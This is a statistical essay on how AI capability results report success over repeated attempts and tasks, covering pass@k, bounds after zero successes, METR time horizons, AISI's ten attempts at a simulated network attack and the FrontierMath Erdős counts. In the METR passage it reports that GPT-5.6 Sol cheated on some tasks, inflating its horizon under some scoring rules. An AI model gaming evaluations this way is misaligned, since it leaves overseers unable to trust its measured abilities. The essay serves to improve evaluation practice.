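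The ratios can mislead a reader who cares about pass@1000 itself. The factor of 2,612 corresponds to a pass@1000 between 92.4% and almost 100%, which is a narrower range than the 22.5% to 49.7% for the factor of 1.5. The large ratio matters more when the reader cares about failures, for instance when a "success" is a harmful answer and a developer wants to know how many requests would produce no harmful answer in a thousand attempts.

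The narrow ranges from 64 attempts depend on the mix of problems. On GSM8K, a single problem with p = 0.0013 accounts for all the failures, and every other problem has a p above 0.2, so the counts clearly separate it from the rest. The ranges also assume that the evaluator knows exactly what share of tasks has each count, but 128 tasks give only a rough estimate of those shares. Singh and Singh provide a simple interval that is valid for any number of tasks and any distribution of p. For Llama-3-8B on 128 MATH problems with 16 attempts each, the interval for failure after 1,000 attempts typically runs from almost zero to 42%.

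### Bounds on the worst tasks

Task CVaR isn't a polynomial in p, so in general no fixed number of attempts identifies it. The moments do limit it, however. Let m be the mean of p over tasks and s its standard deviation, both of which two attempts per task identify. Then the average success probability on the worst fraction q of tasks is at most m, and at least:

m − s × √((1 − q)/q)

For the proof, suppose the worst fraction q of tasks averages m − d. The remaining tasks must then average m + dq/(1 − q) to keep the overall mean at m. The variance between these two groups is qd² + (1 − q) × (dq/(1 − q))², which simplifies to d²q/(1 − q). This variance can't exceed the total variance s², so d is at most s√((1 − q)/q).

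With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst tenth of tasks must have an average success probability of at least 60%. For the worst hundredth, the bound is below zero, so it is uninformative. The bound for the worst tenth is also uninformative whenever the standard deviation is more than a third of the mean, as it is for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on Rupawalla's banking tasks.

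Two systems with the same bound can have different averages on their worst tasks. C and D both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so each must average at least 20% on its worst half of tasks. C averages exactly 20% and D averages 32%. On the worst 18% of tasks, D does worse, averaging zero while C averages 20%. Three attempts per task can't show which system is worse on either the worst half or the worst 18%.

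More attempts narrow the range for task CVaR much faster than for pass@1000. Task CVaR depends on averages of max(t − p, 0) for different cutoffs t, and a polynomial of degree n can approximate this function with an error of roughly 0.07/n. Twenty attempts per task, with unlimited tasks, would therefore determine the average over the worst tenth to within about 7 percentage points. With a realistic number of tasks, sampling error would add to this uncertainty.

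### Forecasts beyond the observed attempts

To forecast pass@k for k above n, an evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution of p. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution. They find the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution.

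They criticise the common alternative of fitting a straight line to log-transformed pass@k values and extending it. The values for different k come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are more precise than others. A power law may also hold only for large k, in which case the line fits the wrong part of the curve. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

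Kazdan and colleagues also allocate attempts differently, giving each new one to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because hard problems determine pass@k for large k. This is nearly the opposite of the best allocation for estimating the average. They tested the whole method on problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to determine the true values. Its forecasts were closer to those values than the forecasts of earlier methods.

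That is good evidence for the method on data like these, but the theorem still applies. For example, a beta distribution with both parameters at about 0.89 fits the three-attempt results of C and D perfectly and forecasts a pass@100 of 98.6% for both systems. This is close for C but 17 points too high for D. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited attempts, their fitted forecast need not approach the true pass@k, because the real probabilities may not follow a beta distribution.

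Singh and Singh measured the error at k = 1,000 for a beta distribution fitted to counts from 64 attempts per problem, without the adaptive sampling. The forecast of average failure was 33% too high for Llama-3-8B on MATH, 43% too high for Llama-3-70B on MATH and 6% too high on CodeContests. On GSM8K it was about 200 times too low, because a smooth two-parameter curve fitted to a large group of easy problems cannot also represent one isolated hard problem. The forecast pass@1000 on GSM8K was 99.999%, while the true value was about 99.8%. That difference is trivial unless the aim is to measure rare failures.

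An evaluator can check a forecast by fitting it to some of the attempts and predicting the rest. If a forecast fitted to 8 attempts accurately predicts the results for 64, the assumed shape is more plausible, but the forecast for 1,000 could still be wrong. Kazdan and colleagues note that they could test forecasts only up to 10,000 attempts, while AI companies may need to predict behavior over far more.

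*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues for replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success probability. For each question, the default method starts by treating every value of the success probability p as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, it estimates p as (c + 1)/(n + 2). The average of these estimates over all questions ranks models in exactly the same order as the plain success rate, but it comes with an interval. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

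Ranking two models with similar averages takes many attempts per question. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, they were ranked correctly 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in the ranking took about 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 per model, and even then the result applies only to those 30 questions.

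Their case against pass@k is weaker. On problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, the ranking by their score settled after 44 attempts per question on average, while the best pass@k ranking took about 70. But the target for both was the ranking by average success over all 80 attempts. pass@k measures something else, and on Thinkingbox it ranked the models differently from the success rate. An evaluator who wants to know what retries can achieve should accept the extra noise or run more attempts.

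The Bayesian score doesn't solve the problem of tails either, and Hariri and colleagues don't claim that it does. Treating all values of p as equally likely is harmless for an average, but it is a strong assumption near zero. For a question with no success in 16 attempts, it implies a 98% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000. By contrast, 87 of the 140 problems in the CodeContests data had no success in 10,000 attempts.

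### What zero successes allow one to conclude

When a system fails all n attempts at a task, the usual formula for the standard error, √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/n), gives zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't establish that p is zero. A better summary is the largest p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is close to 3/n once n is large:

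| Attempts, all failures | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest p not ruled out | 45% | 14% | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.03% |

If the chance of success per attempt, p, is at the 95% upper confidence bound after n failures, another n attempts would include a success 95% of the time. So a test with no successes does little to rule out success by someone who can make as many attempts as the tester did. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5% chance of success on a given task, the tester needs about 58 times k failures in a row. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 failures.

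Pooling failures across tasks can make a system's average success probability seem lower than the evidence supports. Suppose a system fails all twenty attempts at each of 100 randomly drawn tasks. Pooling the 2,000 failures would put its average success probability below 0.15% with 95% confidence. But if the system always succeeded on 3% of the tasks in the population and never on the rest, a sample of 100 tasks would include no solvable ones 4.8% of the time. The valid 95% upper limit for the average is therefore about 3%, the same as with one attempt per task. The extra attempts do lower the upper limit for the 100 tested tasks themselves. With 95% confidence, none of them has a success probability above 14%.

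That last limit applies only when every tested task shows zero successes. It doesn't apply to tasks that an evaluator selects afterwards for having none. If a system had a p of 14% on each of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, it would still fail all twenty attempts on about 25 of them.

An observed success rate of zero is consistent with any small p, so how a calculation treats it can change the result. Singh and Singh computed average failure after 1,000 attempts on CodeContests in two ways. Treating observed zeros as true zeros gave 71.3%. Adding half a success and half a failure to every problem's record, a common statistical convention, gave 67.8%, even though every problem had at least 10,000 attempts.

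A perfect record needs the same caution. Twenty successes in twenty attempts are compatible with a success probability p of 86%, and at that p the chance of another twenty in a row is 5%.

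## Which tail published capability results report

Most published capability results give a headline number and a note on method rather than a full table of tasks and attempts. Readers have to work out from the note whether the number averages over attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or comes from a single task.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This horizon is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, experts attempt most of the tasks to establish the human times, and the agent makes six independent runs at each task.

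METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 80% at a shorter length, h × 4^(−1/b), which is the 80% time horizon.

Both horizons are based on averages over attempts and over tasks of about the same length, and neither involves a maximum. A system with an even chance on every two-hour task would be at 50% for that length, and so would a system that always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. METR places a system with a two-hour horizon "somewhere in between" these two. Its example is an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another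 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5 therefore solved about two thirds of these tasks at least once in repeated runs, and one third every time. If its overall success rate was about half, the total variance was 1/4. The third of tasks with mixed results can add at most 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 of within-task variance, so at least two thirds of the variance lay between tasks, and GPT-5 was closer to B than to A. The true between-task share is probably somewhat lower, because a task with p = 0.9 still produces six successes in a row 53% of the time.

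A reader can conclude that GPT-5 had roughly a 50% chance of succeeding at a new task of this kind and length. The horizon alone doesn't show whether a retry would help.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as of October 6, 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
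| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR last added a model in May, so the list has no time horizon for newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Mythos is especially uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long.

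Metavert considers the 80% horizon the better guide to how much work an agent can do without review. That horizon is stricter, but it doesn't measure consistency over attempts, since systems like A and B can both reach 80% at the same length.

The gap between the two horizons is some evidence that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. If an agent ran the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, on every task, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. In the table, the 80% horizon is only 10% to 23% of the 50% horizon, so success falls more gradually than that. We would expect this if some short tasks were too hard for the agent and some long ones were easy for it. It isn't proof, since the intervals are wide and an agent whose risk is highest at the start of a task could produce a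 similar curve.

People sometimes mistake the horizon for a maximum over tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, says the figure depends on "the longest task that the model can complete", although it also describes the curve correctly. The two horizons for GPT-5.4 determine its whole curve. At 16 hours, nearly three times the model's 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of about 32%. It would therefore be unremarkable for GPT-5.4 to complete a single 16-hour task or to fail a one-hour task.

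METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to what a safety engineer wants. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. For example, if GPT-5.4's curve held for tasks that short, its 99% horizon would be about 45 seconds.

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes and what it counts as success. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite, changed its software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. The scoring of cheating made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any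 of the three figures robust.

### Ten attempts at one simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

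These are repeated attempts at one task, so the counts estimate a single p. For three successes in ten, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. It excludes only values of p for which the chance of three or more successes, or of three or fewer, is below 2.5%. For six in ten, the interval is 26% to 88%. If both versions had the same p and nine successes between them, their counts would still differ by three or more 37% of the time. The two counts are therefore weak evidence of improvement. AISI's other simulation provides better evidence, because the later version could complete it and the earlier one couldn't.

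Mythos needed only one success to become the first model to complete the attack, so the result depends on the number of attempts. AISI gave Mythos ten attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens, but gave several older models only five. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all five attempts 59% of the time, and all ten 35% of the time. Mythos's lead is probably real, because it also completed more steps on average, 22 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also had ten attempts.

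The average of 22 steps combines three attempts that completed all 32 steps with seven that must have averaged about 18. AISI's chart shows some of this spread because it includes each model's lowest and highest attempts as well as its mean. But that range tends to widen with more attempts, so a model with ten will usually show a wider range than an equally variable model with five.

The result matters most to someone who can retry. If p is at the bottom of the interval, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time, and if p is at the top, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Retrying could be much harder on a real network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. The test also used only one network, so it doesn't measure how p varies between networks, and three successes in ten don't mean that Mythos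 would get into 30% of companies.

On the same page, AISI reports a 73% success rate on a set of expert-level security challenges. That figure averages over both tasks and attempts, with five runs per model, so it doesn't show whether Mythos is closer to system A or system B.

### Two counts for the same open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof assistant.

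The benchmark allows each model one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. These are single-attempt success rates, with no maximum taken over attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, and across all of them the model solved five conjectures at least once. That figure is an upper tail over attempts, but it isn't a pass@k for any k, because the number of attempts varied between problems. The budgets and the agent's setup varied too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore states that Astra's score remains 3%.

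The published costs suggest that higher spending, rather than persistence, explains the rise from two to five. The three additional problems were numbers 1, 548 and 571, and their cheapest solutions cost $405, $363 and $617. Every solution that cost $300 or less was for one of the two problems that Astra had already solved in the benchmark run. The count would probably have stayed at two if the original limit had applied to all the attempts, though an agent with less money to spend might have worked differently. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

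The budget also affected the official score. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the researchers used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but when the researchers recalculated all the costs, that solution came to $405, which was over budget. They removed it, which lowered the score from three to two.

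A third count, which includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch keeps outside solutions separate from benchmark runs and its own additional attempts. Nobody has published a full record of failed attempts for the outside solutions, so they are what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". They show that a solution exists, but not how often a system would find one.

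Another Epoch benchmark, a collection of open problems whose solutions a program can check, uses a scoring rule closer to pass@4. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models get four runs at each problem, and Epoch records any solution the checker accepts. A score of 3% under this rule would be a weaker result than 3% under the one-attempt rule.

Readers can check the same thing in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. "An average of five trials" describes a success rate. "Solved 16 of 20 challenges" is ambiguous unless the card gives the number of trials and says whether one success is enough. If one success is enough, a model with a 5% success rate on every challenge would solve about 16 of the 20 when given thirty trials at each.

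### A profile of reliability

None of these headline figures measures how consistently a system behaves. Rabanser and colleagues propose a profile of twelve measures for this purpose:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rephrased instructions |
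| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures, and does well on a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted the GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks, which contained errors. For the robustness measures, they also had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

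The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. The overall score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but were still sensitive to rephrased instructions. They usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better than that of older models at distinguishing successes from failures, and an operator needs that distinction to decide which results to check.

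The finding on consistency needs some care because the measure depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task. It can't be lower than (2m − 1)², where m is the agent's overall success rate. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time therefore scores at least 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. A model that goes from almost always failing to sometimes succeeding at the same tasks becomes less consistent by this measure. On the hardest GAIA questions in Mustahsan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o would score about 0.82 and the far more successful GPT-5 about 0.62.

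This may explain part of the flat trend on GAIA and why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Comparing models with similar success rates would help separate these explanations. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If the true success rate p is 1/2 on every task, the expected score is 0.2 instead of 0, because the observed rates vary around 1/2 by chance.

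The safety score has a different problem. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall average because rare disasters would disappear there, but the score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation, with a severity of 1, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. The probability and the average severity distinguish these agents, so a reader should look at them instead of the combined score.

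Although the profile gives a lot of information about variation between attempts, none of its twelve measures is specific to the tasks on which an agent does worst. Rabanser and colleagues break some results down by GAIA's three difficulty levels, but two agents with the same profile could still have very different success rates on the tenth of tasks each finds hardest.

### A minimal report that keeps the tails apart

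A useful report of a capability test can be much shorter than a twelve-part profile. It needs to specify the test conditions, the success rate, and the number of successful attempts on each task. Readers can use those counts to calculate pass@k and pass^k, for k up to the number of attempts per task, and to separate within-task from between-task variance. If the tasks must stay secret, the evaluator can publish how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on.

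GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős problems almost meet this standard:

| Item | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 68 open conjectures that one mathematician selected before the test |
| Conditions for the score | One attempt each, up to $300 and 72 hours, with a formal proof checker |
| Success rate | 2 of 68 (2.9%) |
| Successes by task, all attempts | Problem 74: 6 of 6; problem 126: 4 of 4; problem 1: 2 of 4; problems 548 and 571: 1 of 3 each; 56 other problems: none in two to five attempts |
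| Upper tail over tasks | Two problems that the model solved every time |
| Tail over attempts | No valid pass@k or pass^k for k above 1, because budgets and numbers of attempts differ |

The other seven problems seem to have had only one completed attempt each, so the repeats say nothing about them.

The counts by task show that Astra's success on problems 74 and 126 wasn't luck, which neither 3% nor "five solved" reveals. Excluding the benchmark successes that singled these problems out, Astra solved the first in five of five further attempts and the second in three of three. If the setups were similar enough to treat as one system, p is at least 55% on the first and 37% on the second, with 95% confidence for each. Astra resembles system B on these two problems but was erratic on the last three.

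The 56 unsolved problems are a much weaker basis for conclusions, and they were attempted too few times to support a claim of inability. Two failures on a problem are consistent with a p as high as 78%, and five with a p as high as 45%, though 172 failures across the 56 problems make it very unlikely that many of them are that easy.

Four attempts at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt, would have filled the last row of the table and given both a pass@4 and a pass^4 under the same rules. This would have cost at most $81,600, well under half of what the researchers spent. Their spending served another purpose, since larger budgets led to solutions that mathematicians care about.

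Counts by task also help readers compare systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between agents and tasks, meaning that each agent does better on different tasks. A reader can begin to check this with each agent's counts on the same tasks, but not with their success rates alone.

Evaluators should also report which attempts they left out. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, and Adamczewski and Bloom exclude attempts that ended for the same reason. Thinkingbox instead counts server errors as failures. Both rules are defensible, since leaving these attempts out measures the model, while counting them as failures is closer to what a customer would experience.

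When failures differ in severity, the report needs to list the worst ones individually or state how much harm they caused. This could be the most important information in a report on an airline agent, which might issue a wrong refund or leak a passport number. It is unnecessary for the Erdős problems, because a rejected proof harms nobody.
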